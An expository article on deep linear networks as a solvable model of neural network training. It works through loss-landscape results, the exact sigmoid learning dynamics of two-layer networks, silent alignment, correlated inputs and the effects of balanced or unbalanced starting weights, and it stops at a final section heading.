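# Deep linear networks as a model of neural network training, and when they match nonlinear networks at random initialisation

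## What a deep linear network is and what it is for

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. It multiplies its input by several trainable matrices in turn. It has little practical use, because a single matrix could do the same job. Researchers study it because its training is much more complicated than its output, yet they can often solve the training equations exactly, which is almost never possible for the networks used in practice.

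An ordinary feedforward network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and then passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that leaves small values nearly alone and flattens large ones towards 1 or −1. The numbers between input and output are the hidden units. The width n is how many of them a hidden layer has, and the depth L is the number of weight matrices. Take out the activation functions and the biases and this remains:

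f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ... W_1 x, with L at least 2.

Suppose a two-layer linear network has a first matrix W_1 with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a second matrix W_2 with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). W_1 sends the input (1, −2) to (−1, −2), which W_2 then sends to (−1, −3). The product M = W_2 W_1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and it also sends (1, −2) to (−1, −3). M gives the same output as the network for every other input too. With a ReLU between the two layers, the network sends (1, −2) to (0, 0) and the opposite input, (−1, 2), to (1, 3). No single matrix can do this, because a matrix always sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs.

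Extra layers can even reduce the set of matrices a network can represent. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that uses deep linear networks as its introductory model, gives the extreme case of a hidden layer with one unit. The input has to pass through a single number, so every output lies on one line. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so this network's matrix has rank at most 1. M has rank 2, so no network with a one-unit hidden layer can reproduce it.

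Singular value decomposition describes a matrix in more detail than its rank does. It writes any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s, the non-negative factor by which the matrix stretches vectors in that input direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. M has singular values of about 2.618 and 0.382, for the input directions (1, 1.618) and (1.618, −1) respectively. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

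### Two weights instead of one

A network is trained on examples, each an input with a target output, to reduce a loss that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. The loss here is always the squared error. Under random initialisation, the starting weights are drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the weights follow a smooth path described by a differential equation called gradient flow. Nearly all exact results about deep linear networks concern gradient flow.

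The smallest example has two weights, f(x) = abx. Suppose the target is s times x and the inputs have an average square of one. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives the equations that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, reached for each separate component of a larger network (with time in suitable units):

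da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

A model with one weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w, so its speed depends only on the remaining error. With two weights, a and b, each one's speed is the error times the other weight. If s = 1 and both weights start at 0.1, the product ab is 0.01 and grows at a rate of (a² + b²)(s − ab), about 0.02. A single weight at 0.01 would grow at 0.99, fifty times faster. When a and b reach 0.9, the product is 0.81 and grows at 0.31, while a single weight at 0.81 would grow at 0.19. So the two-weight model hardly moves at first and later grows faster than a single weight would at the same value, even though its output is still a linear function of its input.

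The loss is no longer convex either. With one weight it is a parabola, which is convex because the straight line between any two points on the curve never dips below it. With two weights and s = 1, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of ½. There are also infinitely many perfect fits, since any a and b with ab = 1 will do, such as a = 2 and b = ½. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the matrix version, in which multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the network's map unchanged.

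At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, although the loss is well above its minimum. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls as you move away from it along a = b and rises as you move away along a = −b. Gradient descent that starts exactly on a saddle stays there, and if it starts nearby, it leaves slowly.

### Saddles but no bad valleys

Non-convexity is usually a problem because a non-convex loss can have local minima where every small step increases the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere. In the founding result on linear networks, *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proved that networks with two weight matrices and squared error have no such minima, because every critical point (a point where all slopes are zero) is either a global minimum or a saddle. Baldi and Hornik acknowledged that linear units are usually considered uninteresting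 because they compute only linear functions and their layers collapse into one. They studied them anyway, partly because many people believed from simulations that local minima did little harm in nonlinear networks, but nobody had an analytical result to support this.

The matrix M provides an example of these points. Suppose a two-layer network with two hidden units has to learn M from inputs whose components are uncorrelated and each of unit size. The input-output correlation matrix, which is the average product of target and input over the training data, is then M itself. Each pair of singular vectors of M is a mode, and the mode's strength u is how much of it the network has learned (in the two-weight model, u = ab). At a critical point, the network has learned each mode either fully or not at all, and the loss is half the sum of the squared singular values of the unlearned modes, by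 a formula in Wendin and Altafini's survey. The loss at a critical point therefore has four possible values: 3.5 with nothing learned, 3.43 with only the weak mode, 0.07 with only the strong mode, and zero with both. The critical points with the first three values are saddles. With only one hidden unit, the network could learn only one mode, and the global minimum of the loss would be 0.07.

In a separate paper, Baldi warned that lower saddles have fewer directions leading down from them, so they are harder to escape.

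Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the same is true for more layers. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved it 27 years later, showing that for any depth and any widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The proof assumes squared error, no more outputs than inputs, and mild conditions on the data (full rank and distinct eigenvalues). Depth does make the saddles worse, though. Kawaguchi also proved that every linear network with two or more hidden layers has saddles without downward curvature, while networks with one hidden layer have none. For example, with two weights and s = 1, the loss near the origin is roughly ½ − ab, which curves downwards along a = b. With three weights it is roughly ½ − abc, and every second derivative is zero at the origin, so neither the slope nor the curvature there can be used to find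 a way down.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem ruling out bad valleys from linear networks to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that whether a unit is active is random and independent of the input and the weights. Averaging over that randomness turns the ReLU network back into a linear one, so the extension has little bearing on real ReLU networks, where the input and the weights decide which units are active.

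The result fails without the assumption. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least two units and a single output. They proved that such a network has infinitely many bad local minima whenever the data points are distinct and a linear model cannot fit them perfectly, which is the case for almost any real dataset. They chose biases large enough that every hidden unit receives a positive input on every training example. ReLU then changes nothing, so the network is linear in that neighbourhood and the best linear fit is a local minimum. A better solution exists, but it needs some units to switch off on some examples, and no small change to the parameters can achieve that. The proof works even for an activation function with slope 1 on one side of zero and 1.0001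 on the other.

This theorem is about the loss surface. Yun and colleagues don't address whether gradient descent from ordinary starting weights ever reaches these valleys. Still, the best-known fact about linear networks depends on their being exactly linear, so other facts about them may not carry over to nonlinear networks either.

### Why solve the linear case first

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that depth adds no expressive power to a linear network and that such a network will do badly on complex real problems. They argue that it is still an important place to start because it is solvable and its training shares several features with that of nonlinear networks. The error surface is non-convex, the layers interact, the dynamics change as layers are added, and the learning curves show long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, much as in simulations of nonlinear networks.

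More generally, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect solvable networks to build intuition for deep learning, just as simple systems such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom gave physicists much of theirs. They list the features of nonlinear networks that the linear model keeps: a loss landscape dominated by saddles, sharp transitions during training, oscillations when gradient descent takes steps near the largest stable size, and a strong influence of the starting weights on the solution. They also point out that any complete theory of deep learning will have to cover the linear case, a more modest reason that seems to me the hardest to dispute.

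The boldest version comes from Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), who ask theorists in *Position* to prioritise the layered structure over the activation functions "until its limits are fully explored". Their central idea is the dynamical feedback principle, in which the size of one layer sets how fast another learns, as in the two-weight model. They use it to explain several phenomena that people had attributed to the data or to nonlinearity, including grokking (a network generalising long after it has fitted its training data) and the sudden appearance of new abilities. On this view, the linear model is also a diagnostic tool, because any phenomenon it reproduces does not require activation functions.

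Nam and colleagues argue that deep linear networks have already explained phenomena they seemed unable to explain, so nobody yet knows the limits of the model. They also list the objections that nobody uses these networks in practice, that networks lose expressiveness and performance without nonlinearity, and that some phenomena may need nonlinear activations to explain them. Their argument is a fair reason to try the linear model early, but a weaker reason to believe the answer it gives, because two systems can produce the same curve through different mechanisms.

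In other cases, linear networks clearly behave differently from nonlinear ones. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews a classic set-up in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same design. Once the student has enough data, each of its hidden units settles on one unit of the teacher. This specialisation requires nonlinear units. If the units are linear and the teacher adds them up, its output depends only on the sum of their weights, so the student cannot distinguish the units, however much data it has. In a second case, from Nam and colleagues, training either layer of a two-layer linear network alone gives the simple dynamics of a one-layer model. With ReLU, this remains true of the last layer, but training the first layer alone can change the features the network computes.

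### Before training and after it

Using a deep linear network as a stand-in for a nonlinear one requires two separate checks. The first is whether the networks match at random initialisation in the size of the signal after many layers, how similar two different inputs have become, and how well gradients propagate back. These quantities are averages over random draws of the weights and involve no learning. The second is whether the networks match during and after training in the order in which they learn the modes, how long that takes, and the rank of what they have learned. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* makes the same distinction when it describes its linear model as solved, a description it explicitly limits to the statistics at initialisation and does not extend to training.

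A nonlinear network that closely matches a linear one at the start of training may not match it later. For example, the outputs of the linear network abx and the tanh network b·tanh(ax) differ by about a third of one per cent at a = b = 0.1 and x = 1, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If the training target is 4x, the linear network reaches it at a = b = 2, where its output for x = 1 is 4, but the tanh network's output at the same weights is 1.93. The two networks have nearly the same slopes at first, so they begin training similarly, but they must diverge later, and measurements at the start don't show how much of the learning will be over by then. Saxe and colleagues found that a tanh network roughly followed their linear solution on the task they tried, but they added that this probably depended on the problem.

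## Solving the training of a two-layer linear network

A two-layer network with n hidden units has to learn a whole matrix, while the two-weight model learns a single number. Saxe and colleagues showed that, under a few assumptions, the problem of learning the matrix splits into separate copies of the two-weight model, one for each mode. This gives a formula for the strength of each mode at any time during training. The formula predicts that the network learns the modes in decreasing order of singular value.

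### The training equations

The network computes W_2 W_1 x, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the training examples. Because the error is squared, the gradient depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix C, which is the average of y xᵀ, where y is the target, and the input correlation matrix Q, which is the average of x xᵀ. The network therefore trains in the same way on any two data sets with the same C and Q. With another loss, such as the cross-entropy loss common in classification, the gradient would depend on other details of the data, and the derivation would fail at this step.

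Gradient flow on this loss gives

τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀ (C − W_2 W_1 Q)
τ dW_2/dt = (C − W_2 W_1 Q) W_1ᵀ

The bracket is the part of the correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. Each layer changes at a rate equal to this part times the other layer, as in the two-weight model. The constant τ sets the unit of time, and it equals one over the step size if t counts gradient steps on the full data set.

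Gradient flow is an assumption too, since real training takes finite steps. If the two layers share a mode with singular value s equally, the largest curvature of the loss near the fully learned mode is 2s. A step size above 1/s then makes the mode oscillate instead of settling. The mode with the largest singular value therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

### Splitting the problem into modes

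The next assumption is that the inputs are white, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of one. Q is then the identity matrix and drops out, leaving C − W_2 W_1 in the bracket. The singular value decomposition of C is U S Vᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and S holds the singular values s_1, s_2 and so on.

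Saxe and colleagues then write both layers in terms of these directions, with W_1 = A Vᵀ and W_2 = U B. U and V only rotate or reflect the axes, which preserves lengths and angles, so gradient flow keeps its form. Stretching the axes would change that form, so you cannot train on correlated inputs and then whiten them afterwards by a change of variables.

Column i of A, written a_i, holds the n weights from input direction i to the hidden units. Row i of B, written b_i, holds the n weights from the hidden units to output direction i. The dot product a_i·b_i is the strength u_i of the mode. The product a_i·b_j, for two different modes, is crosstalk: input direction i leaks into output direction j, although C contains no such connection. In these variables the equations become

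τ da_i/dt = (s_i − a_i·b_i) b_i − sum over j ≠ i of (a_i·b_j) b_j
τ db_i/dt = (s_i − a_i·b_i) a_i − sum over j ≠ i of (b_i·a_j) a_j

The first term in each line represents cooperation within a mode. As long as the mode is weaker than s_i, a_i grows towards b_i and b_i grows towards a_i. The sum represents competition between modes, which pushes a_i away from the b_j of every other mode until the crosstalk is gone. This competition couples all the equations, which makes them hard to solve.

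A special choice of starting weights removes the crosstalk. Each mode i is assigned its own unit vector in the space of hidden units, perpendicular to all the others, and a_i and b_i both start along that vector. All the crosstalk terms are then zero. The cooperation terms change only the lengths of a_i and b_i, never their directions, so the crosstalk stays at zero throughout training. The hidden layer needs at least as many units as there are modes, so that every mode can have its own vector.

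Wendin and Altafini call a network aligned if the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next. They call it decoupled if, in addition, the first layer's input directions and the last layer's output directions match those of the data. They show that gradient flow does not in general preserve alignment, but it does preserve decoupling. Starting with a decoupled network is impractical because it requires the singular value decomposition of the task before training begins.

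### The sigmoid solution

Each mode now has just two numbers, the lengths a and b, and they follow the equations of the two-weight model. The quantity a² − b² never changes, because a² and b² grow at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab)/τ. If a and b start equal, they therefore stay equal (layers of unequal size follow a different curve). Then a² = b² = u, and the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

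This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. While u is tiny it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and as u approaches s the growth dies away. Separating the variables and integrating from the starting strength u_0 gives the time the mode takes to reach strength u, and inverting that gives the strength at time t:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u_0) / (u_0(s − u)) ]
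u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u_0)

The curve is a sigmoid, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It reaches s/2 at the half-learning time (τ/2s) ln(s/u_0 − 1). If u_0 is zero, this time is infinite because the mode starts on a saddle.

Suppose a task has three modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1, and let τ = 1 and u_0 = 0.001.

| Time at which the mode reaches | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
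|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of s | 0.76 | 1.35 | 2.35 |
| 50% of s | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 90% of s | 1.31 | 2.45 | 4.55 |
| 50% of s, starting from u_0 = 0.000001 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| 50% of s in a one-layer network | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row comes from a comparison in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). With a single weight matrix, each mode behaves like the one-weight model and approaches s exponentially. A mode with a singular value of 4 has four times as far to go as one with a singular value of 1, but it also moves four times as fast, so all the modes reach half strength together at τ ln 2. The data are the same in both networks, so the order of learning comes from the second layer. With two layers, the singular value sets the rate of exponential growth, and small differences in that rate become large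 differences in strength.

The 2018 paper applies this to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The mode that separates animals from plants has a larger singular value than the mode that separates the bird from the fish, because it accounts for more of the data, so the network learns it first. The solution also gives each item's position along a mode in the hidden layer, which is √u times its position along the mode's input direction, apart from an arbitrary rotation. The canary and the salmon therefore have almost the same hidden representation until the network learns the bird-fish mode.

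### Plateaus and drops in the loss

With white inputs, the loss is half the sum of the squared gaps s − u, plus the error of the best linear fit. In the example, the strongest mode grows more than fiftyfold by t = 0.5, but only from 0.001 to 0.054, so the loss falls only from about 10.5 to 10.3. By t = 1.3 the loss is down to 2.3. Exponential growth from a small start thus produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

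The later plateaus depend on the initial strength u_0. With u_0 = 0.001, the second mode is already rising when the first one finishes, so the loss curve has only a bend between the two drops. A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever u_0 is. The wait before the rise gets longer as u_0 shrinks, and by more for weak modes than for strong ones. Starting from u_0 = 0.000001 therefore separates the drops. Training then passes near the saddle where the network has learned only the strongest mode, which has a loss of 2.5, and later near the saddle where it has learned only the two strongest, which has a loss of 0.5. The training loss is 2.44 at t = 2.6 and 0.48 at t = 5.

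### Why random starting weights come to fit the formula

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula in simulations that started from small random weights, where competition is present. They trained a network with 32 hidden units on 32 orthogonal inputs, one for each leaf of a five-level binary tree, and each input had 1,000 features as its target. Each feature's value started at the root and passed down the tree with a 10% chance of flipping at each branch, so neighbouring leaves shared most of their features. The simulated strengths rose in the predicted order along similar sigmoids. Using 100 random starts, Saxe and colleagues also measured how much later than predicted the modes reached half strength, and attributed the delay to competition. They call the formula a "reasonable approximation" for random starts in one place and an excellent one in another. The simulations support its predictions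 of the order and shape of the curves better than its predictions of exact times.

Random weights are far from aligned with the modes, so even this much agreement needs an explanation. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that small weights align early in training, before the loss has visibly changed, an effect they call silent alignment.

While all the weights are small, every product of two weights is negligible next to s_i, so the equations above reduce to τ da_i/dt = s_i b_i and τ db_i/dt = s_i a_i. The sum a_i + b_i then grows as e^(s_i t/τ), while the difference a_i − b_i shrinks at the same rate. After a time of about τ/s_i the sum dominates, so a_i and b_i have the same direction and length, as the formula assumed.

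It also assumed that different modes use perpendicular directions. Random vectors in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, and competition between modes removes the remaining overlap. Once the network has learned a strong mode 1, the part of a weaker mode 2 that lies along the same direction shrinks at the rate (s_1 − s_2)/τ. The weaker mode therefore loses some of its initial strength, which would explain why the simulated modes are learned later than predicted but still reach the correct strength.

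Alignment takes about τ/s however small the scale σ of the starting weights, but the wait before the loss falls is proportional to (τ/s) ln(s/σ²). With s = τ = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 13.8, while the alignment time stays at about 1. Atanasov and colleagues saw the same gap in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. They tracked its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel had aligned with the task by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300.

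With several modes, alignment finishes before learning begins only if the weakest mode aligns before the network learns the strongest. Atanasov and colleagues give the condition for this, which amounts to s_max/s_min being much smaller than ln(s_max/u_0). In the worked example the two sides are 4 and 8.3, so the condition barely holds. If the singular values spanned a factor of 100, u_0 would have to be far below e^(−100), which is impractically small. The formula can still hold when the condition fails, because each mode needs to align only before its own rise, but the alignment of the weak modes is then no longer silent.

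### When the inputs are not white

Real data violate the whitening assumption more often than any of the others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, have similar values, so Q is far from the identity. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a paper on exact solutions for two-layer networks, calls the assumption "quite strong" and acknowledges that relaxing it rules out an exact description of training.

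Saxe and colleagues worked out one exception in an appendix. The matrix D = VᵀQV expresses Q in the input directions of the modes. If D is diagonal, the inputs vary along the same axes as the task, though by different amounts, and the modes still separate. Mode i then follows τ du/dt = 2u(s_i − d_i u), where d_i is its entry in D. Its early growth still depends only on s_i, but it levels off at s_i/d_i. Saxe and colleagues found that D is approximately diagonal for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. More recent papers rely on the same exception, including *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) and *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024). The 2024 paper also reports that adding biases to a linear network substantially changes early training. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals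 one, so it is correlated with any input whose average is not zero.

If D is not diagonal, the network first learns the wrong direction. For a single output with target β·x, the target direction is β, but the correlation between input and output points along Qβ, which is tilted towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. Small starting weights align with Qβ because it is the only direction in the gradient at first. Atanasov and colleagues showed that the first layer must later turn from Qβ to β, and that the alignment is no longer silent because this turn happens while the loss is falling.

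Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) followed this turn in detail in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*. In their main simulation, the inputs have a variance of 21 along one direction, the spike, and 1 along the others. The target direction β is 73 degrees from the spike, but Qβ is 9 degrees from the spike, so the network first learns a direction 64 degrees from the target. The loss plateaus, drops sharply as the strength along Qβ follows its usual sigmoid, and then declines smoothly while the weights turn towards β. The length of Qβ sets the speed of the first phase, and the much smaller input variance in the remaining direction sets the speed of the second.

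The white-input formula would predict a single sigmoid here, because a network with one output has only one mode. Watanabe and colleagues found that the second phase disappears if there is no spike, or if the target is parallel or perpendicular to the spike. In each of these cases β lies along a principal axis of the inputs, so D is diagonal and the exception applies. Even with one spike and one output, they reduced training to two equations but could not solve them in general.

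### Applying the solution to a data set

1. Compute C and Q from the inputs and targets in exactly the form in which the network will receive them.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of C and compute D = VᵀQV. If D is close to the identity, use the formula as it stands. If D is diagonal, use the version with d_i. If D has large off-diagonal entries, either whiten the inputs and train on the whitened data, or do not use the formula. Treat modes with nearly equal singular values as a group, because the directions within the group are arbitrary.
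3. Set τ to one over the step size if each step uses the full data set, and count time in steps. If the network updates after each of P examples, τ is one over P times the step size, and t counts passes through the data. For full-data steps on white inputs, keep the step size well below 1/s_1.
4. Estimate u_0 for each mode as the squared length of (a_i + b_i)/2, the part of the starting weights that grows. If all the weights have standard deviation g, this is about ng²/2, or 0.005 for 100 hidden units and g = 0.01. Do not use a_i·b_i, which is close to zero in a random start and may be negative.
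5. Plot u(t) for each mode and mark the half-learning times. For white inputs, add half the sum of the squared gaps s_i − u_i to the error of the best linear fit. This gives the predicted loss curve.
6. During training, compute UᵀW_2W_1V at regular intervals. Its diagonal entries are the measured mode strengths, and its off-diagonal entries are the crosstalk.

These measurements can help identify which assumption failed. If weak modes arrive late, and the crosstalk rises for a while and then fades, the cause is competition left over from the random start, which a wider hidden layer should reduce. If the crosstalk persists to the end of training, or the loss drops sharply and then has a long tail instead of following the single sigmoid the formula predicts, the inputs are correlated across modes. If the crosstalk fades but a mode levels off at a value other than s_i, it may have settled at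 s_i/d_i. If a mode's strength oscillates around its final value, the step size is too large. If the modes rise with no initial plateau, the starting weights were too large, or much larger in one layer than in the other.

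## Choosing the starting weights: size, balance and width

The sigmoid formula assumes starting weights that are small, aligned with the task and equal in the two layers. Ordinary random weights often meet none of these conditions. The starting weights also affect the network throughout training, because gradient flow preserves one of their properties exactly.

### What gradient flow cannot change

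Write E for the bracket in the training equations, C − W_2 W_1 Q, so that τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀE and τ dW_2/dt = E W_1ᵀ. The product rule gives

τ d(W_2ᵀW_2)/dt = W_1EᵀW_2 + W_2ᵀEW_1ᵀ
τ d(W_1W_1ᵀ)/dt = W_2ᵀEW_1ᵀ + W_1EᵀW_2

The right-hand sides are equal, so the difference W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training. Both terms are matrices with one row and one column per hidden unit. W_1W_1ᵀ contains the dot products between the units' incoming weight vectors, and W_2ᵀW_2 contains those between their outgoing weight vectors.

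E cancels regardless of its value, so the result holds for any data and any loss that depends on the weights only through W_2W_1. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, list the corresponding conserved quantities for other networks. A deeper linear network has one such matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. A ReLU network conserves only the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the sum of a hidden unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights.

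Gradient descent with a finite step size η conserves the difference only approximately, with an error of order η² per step. If the difference drifts noticeably in a linear network, the steps are too large for gradient flow to describe the run.

### Lazy and rich training with two weights

In the model f(x) = abx, the conserved quantity is λ = b² − a². It determines which of the perfect fits on the curve ab = s training reaches, and it also affects the speed. Since (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4u², the strength u = ab follows

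τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

When λ = 0 and u is positive, this is the logistic equation, whose solution is the sigmoid. If |λ| is much larger than 2s, the square root hardly changes and the error decays exponentially at the rate |λ|/τ. That rate doesn't depend on s, so strong and weak modes reach half strength at the same time, as in a one-layer network.

Here are four runs with s = τ = 1:

| Start (a, b) | λ | End (a, b) | Time to halve the error |
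|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.03 | 0 | 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | 1.27, 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 10, 0 | −100 | 10.0005, 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.05 |

When training starts from (a, b) = (10, 0), b rises to 0.1 and a barely moves. This is lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its weights and hidden features hardly change. When training starts from (0.03, 0.03), both weights grow about 33-fold, and so does the hidden feature ax. This is rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially.

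The neural tangent kernel makes the distinction between lazy and rich training precise. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the product of the output's derivatives at x and x′ with respect to a weight, summed over all the weights. For the two-weight model this gives (a² + b²)xx′. The factor a² + b² rises from 100 to 100.02 in the lazy run and from 0.0018 to 2 in the rich one. A network with a constant kernel trains like a linear model with fixed features, which makes lazy training easy to analyse.

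The lazy run is about 500 times faster in units of t, but only about 10 times faster in steps. The loss is more sharply curved in the lazy run, so the largest stable step size is 0.02, compared with 1 at the end of the rich run. The lazy solution is also more sensitive to noise in its weights. Adding a little random noise to the trained weights raises the expected loss about 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). *From Lazy to Rich* proves a matrix version of this result for networks with equal input and output dimensions. Solutions with λ = 0 are the most robust to noise in the weights, while λ does not change the effect of noise in the inputs.

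### Balanced weights

The run from (3, 3) starts with large weights, has no plateau, and still ends at the same point as the run from (0.03, 0.03). Its layers are balanced, meaning that W_2ᵀW_2 = W_1W_1ᵀ. Wendin and Altafini point out that any start near the origin is nearly balanced, because both matrices are tiny there. This helps explain why the sigmoid formula works for small random weights, although training from them begins with a long plateau.

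You can also build balanced weights of any size by taking the singular value decomposition U_0S_0V_0ᵀ of the map you want the network to start with, picking any orthogonal matrix R, and setting W_1 = R√S_0V_0ᵀ and W_2 = U_0√S_0Rᵀ. Unlike an aligned start, this requires no knowledge of the task.

Balance simplifies the mathematics because it ties each layer to the product Z = W_2W_1. The matrix ZZᵀ equals the square of W_2W_2ᵀ, and ZᵀZ equals the square of W_1ᵀW_1. With white inputs the product therefore follows an equation of its own:

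τ dZ/dt = √(ZZᵀ)(C − Z) + (C − Z)√(ZᵀZ)

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved this case exactly, building on a formula that Fukumizu published in 1998. Place W_1ᵀ on top of W_2 to form one tall matrix H, whose starting value is H_0. The blocks of HHᵀ are then the network's map Z and the two matrices W_1ᵀW_1 and W_2W_2ᵀ, and the solution is

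HHᵀ(t) = e^(Ft/τ) H_0 [I + H_0ᵀ G(t) H_0]⁻¹ H_0ᵀ e^(Ft/τ)

F is a block matrix with Cᵀ at the top right, C at the bottom left and zeros elsewhere. G(t) is the integral of e^(2Fr/τ)/τ over r from 0 to t. The exponentials make each mode grow at its own rate, and the inverse makes that growth level off. For a single mode with a = b, the formula reduces to the sigmoid.

The solution requires white inputs, balanced weights, and full rank in both C and the starting map. It doesn't require alignment, so it includes the crosstalk between modes that the sigmoid formula leaves out. In a network with two inputs and two outputs, Braun and colleagues found that crosstalk stays near zero when the starting weights are small, but can peak temporarily before the modes are fully learned when the starting weights are of intermediate size.

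A further condition excludes starting weights that oppose the task. If a = 0.5, b = −0.5 and s = 1, both weights shrink towards zero and training ends at the saddle. Braun and colleagues had this problem when they trained a network to reverse something it had already learned. The exact solution stayed at the saddle, but small numerical errors let the simulation escape after a long delay. If λ is not zero, the two-weight model does not get stuck there, because the speed √(λ² + 4u²) is never zero.

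If the conditions hold, training always reaches the global minimum and W_1ᵀW_1 ends as V S Vᵀ, where S and V come from the task. The hidden layer therefore represents two inputs as similar to the extent that their target outputs are similar, regardless of the size of the starting weights. Braun and colleagues showed this on a task with eight living things arranged in a hierarchy. Large random weights and large balanced weights both gave fast exponential learning curves, but only the balanced network ended with the hierarchy in its hidden layer.

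This result does not carry over directly to nonlinear networks. When Braun and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks on a sequence of tasks, the weights quickly became unbalanced, and the linear theory failed to predict how much the networks forgot. The loss of balance is unsurprising for ReLU, since only the diagonal of the difference is conserved.

### Unequal layers

*From Lazy to Rich* extends the exact solution to λ-balanced weights, for which W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = λI. Marcotte and colleagues warn that other papers use "λ-balanced" for a weaker condition, that the size of this difference is at most λ. The extension adds −λ/2 to the diagonal of F's top left block and +λ/2 to the diagonal of its bottom right block, which changes a mode's growth rate from s/τ to √(s² + λ²/4)/τ. It still requires white inputs, and the hidden layer must be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and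 output.

Part of that width restriction is unavoidable. If λ is positive, W_2ᵀW_2 = λI + W_1W_1ᵀ has rank n, so the network needs at least n outputs. If λ is negative, it needs at least n inputs. A hidden layer wider than both the input and the output can therefore be λ-balanced only if λ = 0.

The balance condition can't be relaxed much either. Marcotte and colleagues studied two-layer networks with full-rank starting weights and a hidden layer no wider than the larger of the input and output. They proved that unless the weights are λ-balanced, the product Z cannot in general follow an equation of its own. Its path then depends on details of the layers that Z doesn't contain.

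A large |λ| usually makes training lazy, but this also depends on the shape of the network. For example, a network with two white inputs, one hidden unit and one output computes b(a·x), where a is a vector. If the target is x_1 + x_2 and training starts with a = (10, 0) and b = 0, the output weight b rises to 0.1 almost at once, which fits x_1 and removes half the loss. The hidden unit initially doesn't respond to x_2, so a has to turn before the network can fit the rest. It turns at a rate of about 0.02, while b moved at a rate of 100. Cutting the remaining loss tenfold takes about 74 units of time. The run ends with a near (7.07, 7.07), 45 degrees from where it started.

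*From Lazy to Rich* calls this the delayed rich regime. It occurs in networks that narrow from input to output when the first layer's weights start much larger than the second's, and in networks that widen when the second layer's weights start larger. In the narrowing example, starting instead with b = 10 and a = 0 gives lazy training, because b can pass on whatever a learns. When the input and output dimensions are equal, a large imbalance in either direction gives lazy training. The layer with the larger weights then barely changes, and the other layer takes on the structure of the task.

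λ-balanced weights with a tiny λ also give a precise account of small random starts with many modes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, set W_2 to zero and made W_1 a small multiple of a random matrix with perpendicular rows, so that λ = −2ρ for a small ρ. They let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, with fewer hidden units than inputs. For small ρ, silent alignment occurs here too, and a mode with singular value s then emerges at about τ ln(1/ρ)/(2s), much as the sigmoid formula predicts, provided the hidden layer has room for it.

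When the singular values are spread continuously, there are no gaps between successive modes, so the staircase of plateaus and drops becomes one initial plateau followed by a smooth decline. These results rely on the special form of W_1, so they do not directly apply to independent random weights.

### Standard random weights at large width

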